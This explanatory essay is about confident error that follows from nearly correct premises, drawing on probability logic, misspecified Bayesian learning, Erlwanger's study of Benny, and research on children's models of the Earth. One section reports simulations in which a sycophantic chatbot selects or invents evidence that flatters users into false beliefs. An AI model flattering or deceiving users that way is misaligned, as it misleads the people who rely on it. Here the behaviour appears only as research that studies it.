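# How careful reasoning from an incomplete premise leads to confident error

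## What logic and probability theory say about a small error in a premise

A person can reason carefully from a belief that is nearly right and still reach conclusions that are badly wrong. Logicians call the beliefs that an argument starts from its premises. An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if all its premises are true. Few people ever reason from premises that certain, so the useful question is how much doubt a valid argument can carry from its premises into its conclusion. The philosopher Ernest Adams gave an exact answer. Let the uncertainty of a statement, written U, be the probability that it is false. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises:

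U(conclusion) ≤ U(premise 1) + U(premise 2) + … + U(premise n)

If the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise must be false. The chance that at least one premise is false is never more than the premises' separate chances of being false added together, so the conclusion's chance of being false can't exceed that sum either. Adams built a probability logic on this bound, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the first proof to Patrick Suppes, in 1966.

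The bound is also as tight as possible. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, showed that when an argument needs every one of its premises, the conclusion's uncertainty can equal the sum of theirs. If an argument needs fifty premises, each with an uncertainty of 0.02, its conclusion can therefore have a probability of zero. The standard illustration is a lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner. "Ticket 1 will lose" has a probability of 0.999, and so does the same statement about every other ticket. Together, the thousand statements entail that no ticket will win, which is certainly false.

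### Many premises, or one premise many times

If twenty premises each have a 0.98 probability of being true, and their errors are independent, the probability that all twenty are true is 0.98 to the twentieth power, or about 0.67. Each premise seems safe to accept on its own, but a person who accepts all twenty has about a one-in-three chance of believing at least one falsehood. A conclusion that needs all twenty has the same chance of resting on a falsehood.

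That figure assumes that the premises are independent. Without that assumption, Adams's bound allows the joint probability to fall as low as 0.60, which happens if no two premises are ever false together. It can also be as high as 0.98, if they are all false on the same occasions. Adams and Levine treated independence as a further assumption about the world, which logic does not supply, and coined the phrase "deceptively deductive" for arguments that look like pure logic but depend on this assumption.

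Redundant premises make a conclusion less vulnerable to an error in any one of them. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 report that they are Democrats. "Exactly 629 are Democrats" follows from the reports but is unsafe, because a single wrong report would usually make it false. "At least 600 are Democrats" is much safer, because it doesn't depend on any single report. Their refined version of the bound weights each premise by how much the argument needs it. An essential premise has a weight of 1, each of two interchangeable premises has a weight of 1/2, and an irrelevant premise has a weight of 0.

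If someone draws twenty conclusions from a single premise with a probability of 0.95, and every other step is certain, the bound gives each conclusion an uncertainty of at most 0.05. The figure is the same for all twenty taken together, because the bound sums the uncertainties of the premises and only one premise is uncertain. Drawing more conclusions, even a thousand, would not raise it.

When conclusions share a premise, their errors occur together. Suppose someone draws twenty conclusions from premises that each have a 0.95 chance of being true, and assume for simplicity that a conclusion is false exactly when its premise is. On average one of the twenty will be wrong, whether they rest on separate, independent premises or on a single shared one. With separate premises, the chance that all twenty are right is only about 0.36, and the chance that all are wrong is about one in 10^26. With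 a shared premise, the chance that all are right is 0.95 and the chance that all are wrong is 0.05, with no other possible outcome. A person with separate premises will probably run into an occasional mistake and learn to be careful. A person with one premise will see a perfect record or, one time in twenty, build a system that is wrong throughout.

Conclusions drawn from a shared premise can agree with each other whether the premise is true or slightly wrong. If a surveyor's tape has stretched by 2 per cent, the measured lengths of the rooms still add up to the length of the house, the diagonals still obey Pythagoras, and the floor plan still closes without a gap, just as they would with a good tape. Evidence supports a belief only to the extent that it is more probable if the belief is true than if it is false. Agreement among conclusions validly drawn from one consistent premise is equally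 probable either way, so it gives the premise no independent support, however many conclusions agree. Checking the tape against a second one would quickly reveal the error.

Adams's sum also includes only the listed premises. The list usually omits the closure assumption, the unstated belief that the rules or facts one knows are all that matter to the case. Nobody has given this assumption a probability below 1, so it adds no uncertainty to the sum.

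### When the true hypothesis is not on the list

Statisticians can calculate the effects of the same omission exactly. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses, gives each a probability, and after each observation shifts probability towards the hypotheses under which that observation was more likely. If the set does not include the truth, statisticians call the model misspecified. Updating on further observations cannot fix this, because Bayes' rule only redistributes a total probability of 1 among the hypotheses already in the set, so the learner stays certain that one of them is true whatever it observes.

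Suppose a fair coin gives 50 heads in 100 tosses, and an observer assumes the chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.7. The observer starts at even odds. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.4 by 0.4/0.7, and each tail multiplies them by 0.6/0.3. One head and one tail together multiply the odds by 8/7, which seems like weak evidence, but fifty such pairs multiply them by (8/7)^50, or about 794. The observer now believes, at odds of about 794 to 1, that the coin favours tails.

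The arithmetic is correct, and 0.4 is nearer to the truth than 0.7. But the calculation makes 0.4 look almost certainly true when it is only the nearer of the two values. More tosses strengthen this false confidence, so a more diligent observer would reach it sooner. After 200 tosses with 100 heads, the odds in favor of 0.4 are about 630,000 to 1.

The statistician Robert Berk proved the general result in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966). Under certain conditions, as observations accumulate, the learner's probability concentrates on the set of hypotheses closest to the truth, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. That set contains only the truth when the model is correct, but it may contain several hypotheses when the model is incorrect, and the learner's beliefs then need not settle on one of them.

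In words, the divergence of a hypothesis is the average rate, per observation, at which evidence would count against it in a direct comparison with the truth. For an event with true probability p, to which the hypothesis gives probability q, the formula is:

D(p, q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. For the fair coin, the hypothesis of 0.4 has a divergence of about 0.020 and the hypothesis of 0.7 about 0.087. The gap between them is 0.067 per toss, or 6.68 over 100 tosses, and e to the power 6.68 gives the odds of 794 to 1 (allowing for rounding). Because a fixed gap is multiplied by the number of observations, the odds rise exponentially and certainty grows without limit, even when the best hypothesis available is a poor one. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*,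 extended the result to far richer models, including ones that estimate whole curves, and found that belief still gathers around the permitted hypothesis with the least divergence from the truth.

The observer of the coin at least backs the better of two wrong hypotheses, but Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, showed that a Bayesian can't count on even that. Their work was prompted by a problem in evolutionary biology, where Bayesian programs often give family trees of species a probability close to 100 per cent, sometimes for trees that conflict with one another. Their simplest case is again a fair coin, but the only hypotheses are that the probability of heads is 0.4 or 0.6. These are equally wrong, so the tosses provide no evidence for preferring either, and their probabilities should ideally stay near 50–50. But the odds depend on the difference between the number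 of heads and the number of tails, which chance alone makes large in a long run of tosses. With 1,000 tosses, the probability assigned to the 0.4 hypothesis stays between 1 and 99 per cent in only 27 per cent of data sets, and with a million tosses, in under 1 per cent. Nearly every large data set therefore yields near certainty in one of the hypotheses, with each favoured half of the time.

Making one hypothesis slightly better does not quickly fix this. When the choice is between 0.42 and 0.6, Berk's theorem implies that the probability will eventually concentrate on 0.42, which is closer to the truth. But with 1,000 tosses, 14.8 per cent of data sets still give the worse hypothesis a probability above 99 per cent, and the chance of such a result stays above 1 per cent at every sample size from 36 to 11,611 tosses. Yang and Zhu write that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes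 reliable". The effect occurs only when the hypotheses make distinct predictions, are about equally wrong, and err on opposite sides of the truth. When both err in the same direction, as with 0.4 and 0.42, the probability settles on the better one without this problem.

### When beliefs shape the evidence

So far the damage has come from a short list with wide gaps in it. When the list is rich and the error is small, Berk's theorem implies that the conclusion will be nearly right. For example, someone who estimates a coin's bias from a friend's reports, without knowing that the friend misreads one toss in a hundred, will settle on 0.696 when the true value is 0.7. This result depends on the observer's beliefs having no effect on how the coin falls. Three more recent models drop that condition.

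*Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) studies a person who is certain they are more able than they really are, and who uses Bayes' rule to learn about some outside condition, such as a teammate's talent. When the team does less well than expected, the person does not doubt their own ability, so they conclude that the teammate is weaker than they had thought. They take over more of the work. Because the teammate was in fact perfectly good, the results get worse, and the person takes this as further evidence that the teammate is weak.

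A numerical example shows how large the error can become. Suppose output equals ability plus the outside condition, minus 0.8 for every unit by which the person's action misses the condition. (Heidhues and colleagues use a smooth loss; a linear one keeps the arithmetic simple.) True ability and the true condition are both 0, but the person believes their ability is 1. They begin with the right action, 0, and get an average output of 0, which is less than they expected. If their ability were 1, the condition would have to be about −0.56 to produce this output, so that becomes their estimate. If the action could not change, the estimate would stay there. But the person now shifts the action to −0.56, which lowers output. To explain the new shortfall, they lower their estimate to about −1.05, then to −1.49, and it stops falling only at −5, where the output they expect and the output they get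 are both −4.

An error of 1 about one's own ability has become an error of 5 about the condition. Higher stakes make the result worse. If each unit of mismatch lowers output by 0.9 instead of 0.8, the belief ends at −10. Heidhues and colleagues prove this in general, and they also find that underconfidence leads to a smaller error. A person who *under*rates their own ability by 1 ends up only 0.56 too optimistic about the condition, because the first wrong adjustment lowers output and so checks the optimism that caused it. When a person is overconfident, the lower output instead deepens the pessimism that led to the adjustment.

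The spiral occurs only under certain conditions. In Heidhues and colleagues' main case, the best action must depend in opposite ways on ability and on the outside condition. Delegation fits this case because a more able manager should hand over less, while a manager with a more able colleague should hand over more. The spiral also occurs if the best action depends much less on ability than on the condition. If the two matter only in combination, as when results depend on effort and on the team's total ability, the error about the teammate cancels the error about oneself and the person acts correctly. People need not be certain of their own ability for the spiral to occur. In a variant of the model, the person starts out unsure but overestimates their own contribution, and their belief about the outside condition ends in the same place. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* adds laboratory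 support, reporting that letting biased participants gather new information for themselves did not help and in some cases did harm.

In the overconfidence model, a small enough error about oneself leads to only a small error about the world. *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2020) describes a setting where even a tiny error can lead to a large one. Everyone in a large population wants to know the quality of a new product. Each person gets one private hint, then learns only by seeing whether other people, met at random, buy it. Buying depends on taste as well as quality. If people know how tastes vary in the population, all of them eventually learn the truth. But for any level of quality, there is an arbitrarily small misjudgement of tastes that leads practically everyone to become certain of that level, whatever the product's actual quality.

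Suppose that a person buys a product when their taste plus its quality, as they believe it to be, is more than zero. Tastes follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, but everyone thinks it is 0.95, so they believe people are slightly more alike than they are. Let the true quality be 2, and let everyone start by believing it. In a population with the less varied tastes they assume, a quality of only 1.90 would lead the same share of people to buy, so everyone concludes from the share they see that the quality is 1.90. A few people then stop buying, everyone infers a quality of 1.81 from the new share, and so on. After fifty rounds the belief is down to about 0.15, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. If the true quality were −2, belief would rise towards zero instead. Underestimating the standard deviation by only one part in a thousand also moves belief towards zero,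 but more slowly.

This is a simplified version, in which each person sees what the whole population does in each round. Frick and colleagues prove that beliefs settle at the same points in the full model, where people meet by chance. They call the mechanism decoupling: in the long run, people learn almost entirely from one another's behaviour, which depends on the product only through what people already believe about it. Once the private hints have faded, nothing corrects those beliefs, so a bias of any size has unlimited time to shift them.

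The harm from a small misjudgement of tastes depends on the setting. If private evidence keeps arriving, beliefs respond to the truth, although Frick and colleagues show that very weak evidence leaves people almost as badly off as none. If quality can take only a limited number of values, a small enough misjudgement does no harm, but the more values there are, the smaller it has to be. Belief collapses entirely onto a single value only with a particular kind of misjudgement, such as underestimating how much tastes vary. With other kinds, belief still responds to quality, but only in a few coarse steps.

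### Ideal reasoners and flattering chatbots

In the social model, other people's errors distort the evidence. A chatbot can distort it alone if it tends to agree with whatever its user says, a trait researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether sycophancy could explain why some people came out of long chatbot conversations convinced of outlandish ideas. The Human Line Project, a support group, had documented almost 300 such cases.

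Chandra and colleagues simulated conversations between a chatbot and a user who initially considers a true hypothesis and a false one equally likely. Each round, the user states one of the two hypotheses, with probability equal to her confidence in it. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, each pointing towards the truth with probability 0.6, and tells her about one. With probability π, it chooses the report that will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent that report. Otherwise it picks one of the two items at random and reports it honestly. The user updates by Bayes' rule, assuming that every report is honest and every item is chosen at random. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of eleven values of π, and counted how often the user at some point reached 99 per cent confidence in the false hypothesis.

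With an impartial chatbot this almost never happened. It was significantly more common at π = 0.1, and the rate rose to one half at π = 1, where the chatbot always flatters and the user becomes certain of whichever opinion she voiced first. A chatbot that made false claims at random, regardless of her opinion, also misled users, but less often, so inaccuracy alone does not explain the full effect of flattery.

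When the chatbot could only tell the truth, spirals were rarer but still became more common as π rose. If a user voices the false hypothesis, a flattering but truthful chatbot can report evidence for it whenever at least one of its two items supports it, which happens 64 per cent of the time. Truthful reports chosen at random would support it 40 per cent of the time in the real world and 60 per cent of the time in a world where it was true. The reports she hears are therefore much closer to those expected in the false world than in the real one, so she settles on the nearest hypothesis she has, as Berk's theorem would lead one to expect.

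The naive user, whom the title of Chandra and colleagues' paper calls ideal, is ideal only in her arithmetic, because her model of the chatbot is wrong. They also simulated an informed user, who knows that the chatbot may flatter and infers from its replies how often it does. Her model includes the truth, which protects her considerably. By Ville's inequality, a standard result on accumulating evidence, a Bayesian who starts at even odds with a correct model will reach 99 per cent confidence in the false hypothesis at most one time in 99, averaged over the degrees of flattery she considered possible. In the simulations, the informed user became confident in the false hypothesis much less often than the naive user at every π, but still significantly more often than the impartial baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that range, the flattery was obvious and she discounted it. A chatbot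 that flattered her using only true evidence was harder to detect, and misled her more often, than one that invented evidence.

So sycophancy can harm even a reasoner who knows about it, but the large effects come from a false premise about the source. Small effects still matter when there are many users. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that π is 50 to 70 per cent across leading chatbots. Their simulations do not show that the people in the documented cases reasoned this way.

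### Checking the predictions

Working statisticians know that the true hypothesis may be missing from their list, and they have a remedy. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that after computing the probabilities of the competing models, an analyst should check whether the most probable one fits. The analyst can test whether data simulated from the model look like the real data, and whether the model agrees with observations that weren't used to fit it. In their account, an idealised Bayesian agent is certain that one of the listed hypotheses is the complete truth, but a scientist who uses Bayesian methods needn't be.

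The remedy works very well for the observer of the coin. The table follows a fair coin that always gives exactly half heads. It lists the observer's odds for 0.4 over 0.7 next to the chance that a coin with a true value of 0.4 would give at least that many heads.

| Tosses | Heads | Odds for 0.4 over 0.7 | Chance of so many heads if 0.4 were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2 to 1 | 37 per cent |
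| 100 | 50 | 794 to 1 | 2.7 per cent |
| 200 | 100 | 630,000 to 1 | 0.3 per cent |
| 1,000 | 500 | about 10^29 to 1 | about 1 in 10 billion |

The same tosses that make the odds in favour of one hypothesis extremely high also show that it fits the data very badly. An observer who only compares the two hypotheses will never discover this.

Gelman and Shalizi describe an example from research on American elections, in which Gelman and his co-workers modelled how income affects voting. Their first model gave each state its own starting level but used the same slope for income in all of them. When they plotted the survey responses against the fitted curves for each state, the two did not match. They then let the slope vary by state and found that the gap in voting between rich and poor is much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They could not have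 found this with the first model, because it assumed that the slopes were all the same. They never computed the probability that any of their models was true. After the 2008 election, they found that the improved model also failed when they looked at ethnic groups, so they expanded it again.

A check like this has limits. Ten tosses are too few to reveal a misfit, and even with a hundred, 2.7 per cent is the kind of result that people dismiss. A check can also detect only the sort of misfit it is designed to find. If a coin strictly alternated between heads and tails, a count of heads would make it look fair. And a misfit shows that something is wrong, but not always what. Gelman and Shalizi mention an odd bump in the support for John McCain in one income group in New York. Their data could not explain it, so they would have had to look at other surveys.

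The error is harder to detect when people have already adjusted the false belief to fit the evidence. The overconfident person whose belief has fallen to −5 expects an output of −4 and gets it, and Heidhues and colleagues prove that in the long run such beliefs pass this kind of test even with unlimited data. In the market for the new product, people who have come to believe that its quality is zero correctly expect half the population to buy it. Checking more carefully or for longer doesn't help, because the predictions are correct for the situation that the belief has brought about.

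An observation from outside that situation can expose the error. If the overconfident person went back to an action of 0 for a while, against their own judgement, they would predict an output of −8 and get 0. If they kept assuming their ability was 1, no value of the outside condition would fit both this result and the earlier ones, so the premise about ability would have to be wrong. But they have no reason to try this, because they believe it would be a serious mistake.

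The same applies to the naive user of the truthful chatbot. If she keeps voicing the false hypothesis to a chatbot that always flatters, 64 per cent of the reports support it, where she expects 60, and it would take about 600 exchanges to distinguish that difference from chance. If the chatbot flatters five times in six, the share is exactly the 60 per cent she expects, and no number of these exchanges would reveal the flattery. But if she argued the opposite side for a while, the share of reports supporting the false hypothesis would drop to 20 per cent, whereas with honest reports chosen at random it would stay at 60.

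## Interviews with children about decimals and the shape of the Earth

Schoolchildren who reason from a false premise have an advantage over the simulated user of a flattering chatbot, because someone marks their work against an answer key. *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes a twelve-year-old boy, called Benny, at an American school in the early 1970s. He held on to an elaborate set of false rules even though an aide marked his arithmetic against the key.

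IPI stands for Individually Prescribed Instruction, a programme in which pupils worked alone through a fixed sequence of exercises and tests. Pupils could move on once they scored about 80 per cent. An aide checked each answer against a key, which listed one answer per problem, and returned the paper to the pupil, so the teacher learned of a difficulty only if the pupil told her. Benny had used IPI since second grade. He had an IQ of 110 to 115, was among the few pupils in his class who had completed the most units, and his teacher thought he was one of her best pupils in mathematics. Erlwanger had come to the school to help struggling children, and Benny did not seem to be one of them, but he told Erlwanger that 2/10, written as a decimal, is 1.2.

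### Benny's rules

To turn a fraction into a decimal, Benny added the top number to the bottom number and put a point after the first digit of the sum. If the sum had only one digit, he put the point in front, so 3/2 became .5. He explained that in 1.5, his answer for 5/10, "the one stands for 10" and the 5 showed "how many ones".

When the bottom number is 10, 100 or 1,000, the rule often gives an answer exactly 1 too high, because adding the bottom number to the top adds one whole. With other fractions, the answer has no such regular relation to the true value. Benny turned both 4/11 and 11/4 into 1.5, although 4/11 is less than a half and 11/4 is more than two and a half. When Erlwanger asked him about this pair, Benny saw that they gave the same decimal and found nothing wrong with it. When converting decimals to fractions, he thought .5 could be 3/2, 2/3 or any other fraction whose two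 numbers add up to 5.

For sums with decimals, he first ignored the points and worked with the digits as whole numbers. He then counted the decimal places in the problem and put the same number of places in his answer.

| Problem | Benny's working | Benny's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/10 as a decimal | 2 + 10 = 12 | 1.2 | .2 |
| 429/100 as a decimal | 429 + 100 = 529 | 5.29 | 4.29 |
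| .7 × .5 | 35, two places | .35 | .35 |
| .2 × .3 × .4 | 24, three places | .024 | .024 |
| .3 + .4 | 7, two places | .07 | .7 |
| .44 + .44 | 88, four places | .0088 | .88 |
| 2 + .8 | 10, one place | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 7.48 − 7 | 741, two places | 7.41 | .48 |

Counting decimal places is the right method for multiplication. Seven tenths times five tenths is 35 hundredths, and in general a/10^m times b/10^n is ab/10^(m+n), so the numbers of places add. Addition leaves the size of the unit unchanged. Three tenths and four tenths make seven tenths, just as three apples and four apples make seven apples, so the answer needs one decimal place, not two. Benny applied a sound compositional rule (a rule for how parts combine into a whole) to an operation it does not fit. His closure assumption was that only the digits and the number of places matter, whatever the operation.

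Benny followed his rules so consistently that Erlwanger could write them as formulas. They produced systematic errors, which are wrong answers that come from consistently following a wrong or incomplete procedure. Guessing or forgetting would not produce such a regular pattern. Benny had more rules for fractions. He said there were "100 different kinds" and that he could recite only some of them. Several were correct, and he knew that 3/10 + 4/10 is 7/10. But he also had a special rule for adding tenths to hundredths, which gave 26/110 for 6/10 + 20/100, even though 26/110 is less than 6/10.

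### Why marking did not correct him

Benny's explanation for the crosses on his papers started from a fact, that 1/2 and 2/4 are the same number. He also knew that if the key had 1/2 and he wrote 2/4, the aide would mark him wrong, and he resented it, saying "they have to go by the key". From this he concluded, much more broadly, that an answer the aide marked wrong could still be the right answer in another form.

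Benny worked out 2 + .8 as 1.0, and 2 + 8/10 as 2 8/10. He said that if he swapped these answers he would get both wrong, "but really they're the same, no matter what the key says". He also told Erlwanger that 2 + .3 is .5 in decimals, 2.3 in pictures and 2 3/10 in fractions. Only the last two are correct, but he saw no need to choose among the three.

Benny therefore expected some answers to be marked wrong whether or not his rules were correct, so the marks gave him little reason to doubt his rules. His belief had some support, since the aide did reject correct answers in the wrong form. When he scored below the pass mark of 80 per cent, he looked for a pattern in the key's answers and changed his own to match, which he called "a wild goose chase". He did not change his rules, and he could pass with one answer in five wrong.

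Benny's results visibly conflicted with one another, unlike the lengths measured with the stretched tape. He accepted the conflicts because his belief about equivalent forms let him explain them away, along with the crosses that marked his answers wrong.

Benny thought "a man or someone who was very smart" had invented the rules, and that it took about fifty years because the inventor had to work through all the problems. He believed the rules did not change. He thought a person could make up new ones that would be right in a way, but that other people wouldn't be able to follow them. He compared the way answers came out to magic. When Erlwanger asked him how the whole number 2 could become a decimal once he added .3 to it, Benny said he would really like to know, and that he would go to the library that day to find out who made the rules.

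### Eight weeks of extra teaching

Erlwanger visited the school twice a week for eight weeks, for 45 minutes each time. After the exploratory talks, he retaught Benny decimals and fractions, emphasizing reasons. Benny was eager and eventually seemed to know what he was doing. Five weeks later, Erlwanger interviewed him once more.

Some of the teaching had lasted. Benny now wrote 29/10 as 2.9 and 8/100 as .08, both correct. For 4/11, he no longer answered 1.5 but said, "You can't. You can only work with 10." That is also false, but he had at least stopped using a rule where it gave nonsense. His addition had not changed. He still got .07 for .3 + .4 and 7/10 for 3/10 + 4/10. When Erlwanger put the two answers side by side, Benny defended both because one problem had decimals and the other didn't. He also thought 2/1 + 1/2 was 1, which he could get either by turning 2/1 upside down or by adding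 the tops and the bottoms to make 3/3.

Measuring people troubled Benny more than the crosses had. He found that he was 157.5 centimetres tall and a friend 145.5, and he knew that together they came to 303.0. His written method gave 30.30. This could not be another form of the same answer, because 30 centimetres is only the length of a school ruler. He found similar conflicts in other measurements and made several conjectures about rules, answers and units to explain them. Erlwanger describes him as determined to find an explanation, but does not say that he gave up the rule.

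Unlike the answer key, the heights did not depend on anyone's preference for one form of an answer over another, and they gave Benny a rough idea of how large the answer had to be before he calculated it.

### The curriculum, and the limits of one case

Erlwanger blamed Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI) for Benny's misconceptions. Pupils filled in blanks with short answers, and so many exercises of one type came in a row that a pupil could finish them by spotting a pattern. Erlwanger watched Benny trace over the dotted numerals of a worked example and then race through the rest of the set. Because Benny worked alone, he never had to explain his methods to anyone.

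Erlwanger makes a convincing case that IPI hid the errors, because he shows each step in how it happened. The key gave only one answer to each problem, the paper went straight back to the pupil, and the teacher waited for pupils to approach her. His evidence that IPI caused the errors is weaker. He did not compare Benny with pupils on another curriculum, and children in ordinary classes also acquire faulty procedures, for example in subtraction. He acknowledged that many factors probably contributed, and he asked for research on pupils of other backgrounds and abilities.

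The case is also weak evidence that intelligence makes such errors worse. Benny's IQ of 110 to 115 was higher than that of roughly three-quarters to five-sixths of people. His success on the tests did indirectly protect his errors, because a pupil who failed would have received help sooner. But without a less able child to compare him with, it is impossible to tell whether his ability made his system larger or harder to correct.

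Benny was one of six pupils in Erlwanger's doctoral dissertation, and the journal that published his case printed only one of the others. The study still became famous. Leatham and Winiecke (2014), in *The case of the Case of Benny*, found 253 publications that cite it and sorted 311 references by purpose. The most common purpose (36 per cent) was to show that pupils form their own peculiar conceptions of mathematics. Another 25 per cent used Benny to show that correct answers do not imply understanding, and 13 per cent to criticise programmes like IPI.

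One boy's case is enough to show that a pupil can do well on tests while holding false rules, but not how many pupils do. Leatham and Winiecke defend the case's wider relevance by pointing to the depth of Erlwanger's analysis, and they take its long use by other researchers as a sign that his claims are believable. But all 253 publications rest on one set of interviews, so their agreement adds no observations. Leatham had also found that a number of them got details wrong or made stronger claims than Erlwanger did.

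Concern about this kind of teaching continued after IPI ended. In *Benny goes to college*, Webel, Krupa and McManus (2015) asked whether American colleges were reinventing IPI in the "math emporium", where students take introductory mathematics through software in a computer lab.

### Children's models of the Earth

Benny stated his rules aloud and used them on new problems, so he almost certainly held them. Psychologists have found it much harder to agree on what young children believe about the Earth.

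The argument began with *Mental models of the earth* (Vosniadou and Brewer, 1992), which reports interviews with 60 children aged six to eleven at a school in Urbana, Illinois, twenty each from the first, third and fifth grades. The questionnaire had 48 items, some of which asked for drawings. Because a child might have memorised the answer to "What shape is the Earth?", other questions required reasoning, such as what would happen if the child went on a very long walk. Many children who had drawn a round Earth said they would fall off.

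*Mental Models of the Day/Night Cycle* (Vosniadou and Brewer, 1994), a later paper on the same children, explains how such answers could fit together. Children start with two premises from everyday life: the ground is flat, and things fall unless something holds them up. They expect both to apply to the Earth because they take it to be an ordinary object. Then adults tell them that the Earth is round. A child who keeps both premises can accept this by supposing that there are two Earths, a flat one underfoot and a round one in the sky. Another child accepts that the Earth needs no support but thinks that people do, and puts them on flat ground inside a hollow ball. Vosniadou and Brewer call these compromises synthetic models.

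Jeremy Dean's *How Children Learn the Earth Isn't Flat*, a summary of the 1992 study on the website PsyBlog, gives the counts:

| Model | What the child believes | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | People live all around the outside of a ball | 23 |
| Hollow sphere | People live on flat ground inside a ball | 12 |
| Dual Earth | There is a flat Earth below and a round one in the sky | 8 |
| Flattened sphere | People live on flat areas at the top and bottom of a ball | 4 |
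| Disc | The Earth is flat and round, with an edge | 1 |
| Rectangle | The Earth is flat and oblong, with an edge | 1 |
| Mixed | The answers fit no single model | 11 |

By these figures, 24 of the 60 children had a synthetic model. Vosniadou and Brewer's summary in the 1994 paper suggests a higher number, with synthetic models in most of the first-graders, about half of the third-graders and somewhat less than half of the fifth-graders. The two accounts agree only if some of the children in the mixed group are also counted as having a synthetic model.

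The 1994 paper also covers how these premises affect children's explanations of night. A child who thinks the Earth is flat and rooted in the ground can't easily explain night by saying that the Earth spins, and Vosniadou and Brewer predicted that such children would say instead that the sun goes behind mountains or clouds. They report that most of the children each used one explanation consistently. The Greek philosopher Anaximenes, who also held that the Earth was flat, thought the sun travelled round it at night, hidden behind its higher parts.

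Some older children had learnt that the Earth turns and included this in their own model, in which the sun and moon stay fixed on opposite sides of the Earth. The model explains day and night well, but it also implies that the moon is never up in the daytime. This is false, but most young children have not noticed the moon by day, so they have no observation that contradicts the model.

### Did the interviews create the models?

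If Vosniadou and Brewer are right, many six-year-olds reason sensibly from premises that are nearly right and reach coherent but wrong conclusions. The psychologist Gavin Nobes and his co-workers think much of that coherence came from the researchers.

One objection in *Children's understanding of the earth in a multicultural community* (Nobes, Moore and colleagues, 2003) is that Vosniadou and Brewer drew up their list of models partly from the children's answers, adjusted it after rechecking them, and then used it to classify the same answers. They also allowed each child one answer that did not fit the model. Answers to some pairs of questions were bound to agree, since a child who says the Earth has no edge is unlikely to say that people fall off it. Vosniadou and Brewer showed that the combinations of answers differed from a random shuffle, but correct answers would cluster together anyway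 because some children know more than others.

Nobes and colleagues interviewed 167 children aged four to eight in East London. The children chose among three plastic models of the Earth (a ball, a ball with a flat top and a disc) and answered three more questions by choosing between a correct and an intuitive answer. Many of the younger children knew some facts but not others. Their combinations of answers looked like what separate pieces of knowledge would produce, with no sign that the children had reasoned their way to a hollow or flat Earth.

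The choice of materials matters because a ball with people all over it is hard to draw. In another study by members of the same group, children drew the Earth and chose a plastic model of it two weeks earlier or later, and most children's drawings had little relation to the models they chose. Samarapungavan, Vosniadou and Brewer had already tried to address this problem in 1996 by having children shape the Earth in clay and select from ready-made models. They still found hollow spheres and flat discs, though no dual Earths.

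The dual Earth was always the most doubtful category. In Dean's description, these children said "flat" when the interviewer asked about the ground and "round" when asked about the Earth, as most adults would.

Ready-made choices also have a weakness, because a child who has often seen a globe can pick out the ball without having any idea how people stand on the underside. Keeping the drawings and open questions and changing only the wording gives better evidence. In *Mental models or methodological artefacts?*, Nobes and Panagiotaki (2009) gave 484 adults either the original questions or a clearer version. Many adults who got the original version produced the same drawings and answers that researchers had taken as signs of a naive model in children. Adults who got the clearer version produced substantially fewer of these responses.

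Panagiotaki and co-workers did the same with six- and seven-year-olds. They gave 42 children the original task. Another 85 got a version that began by asking them to imagine looking at the Earth from a spaceship. Nobes, Frede and Panagiotaki (2022), in *Astronomers' representations of the earth and day / night cycle*, set out the results:

| Response | Original wording (42 children) | Clearer wording (85 children) |
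|---|---|---|
| The Earth is round like a ball | 31% | 91% |
| The Earth is round like a disc or circle | 62% | 5% |
| The drawing shows a hollow, dual, flat or flattened Earth | 31% | 8% |
| A long straight walk ends back at the start | 45% | 67% |
| A long straight walk ends at the edge of the Earth | 40% | 25% |

The change in wording greatly affected children's answers to the question about shape. That result needs some caution, because a child who believes in two Earths would also expect to see a round one from a spaceship. The share of drawings that showed an unscientific Earth also fell by about three-quarters, which is harder to explain away.

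For the 2022 paper, 44 professional astronomers and research students at the observatories in Paris and Toulouse answered the original questions. They certainly knew the correct answers, but about 42 per cent of their responses on the characteristics of the Earth counted as unscientific under the original coding. Of the 42 who drew the Earth, only 18 were classed as having a scientific model, even when the researchers took the best of each person's answers. Many could not tell whether "below the earth" meant soil or outer space. One warned that anyone who used the questionnaire as it stood would reach "completely erroneous ideas about children's answers".

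Some of the astronomers' difficulty came from their expert knowledge. More of them described the Earth, accurately, as a flattened ball than as a round one, and several objected that it is meaningless to ask whether the sun moves without saying relative to what. Nobes and colleagues concede that this concern for precision does not explain children's answers, and that the astronomers' results alone can't show why children answered as they did.

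Another difficulty for the objection is that all the astronomers whose models did not count as scientific fell into the mixed group. Ambiguous questions made these experts look inconsistent, but none of them appeared to hold a hollow, dual or flat Earth model, as 22 of the 60 children in Urbana did. Loose coding may account for some of that difference. When Frède and co-workers repeated the original interviews and coding in 2011, they found similar models, but a statistical test showed that the same answers were no more consistent than chance would produce.

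An ambiguous question would not lead a boy to write both 4/11 and 11/4 as 1.5 and explain his method. The children in Urbana, though, had a single interview of 30 to 45 minutes, and much depended on what they took a word like "earth" to mean. On the evidence since 1992, the original counts of children who believed in hollow or double Earths are almost certainly too high. Some children probably do hold a false belief, since a quarter of those asked clearer questions still expected a long walk to end at the edge of the Earth. The two sides still dispute whether those children had worked out a whole model around that edge or had just never thought about it before.

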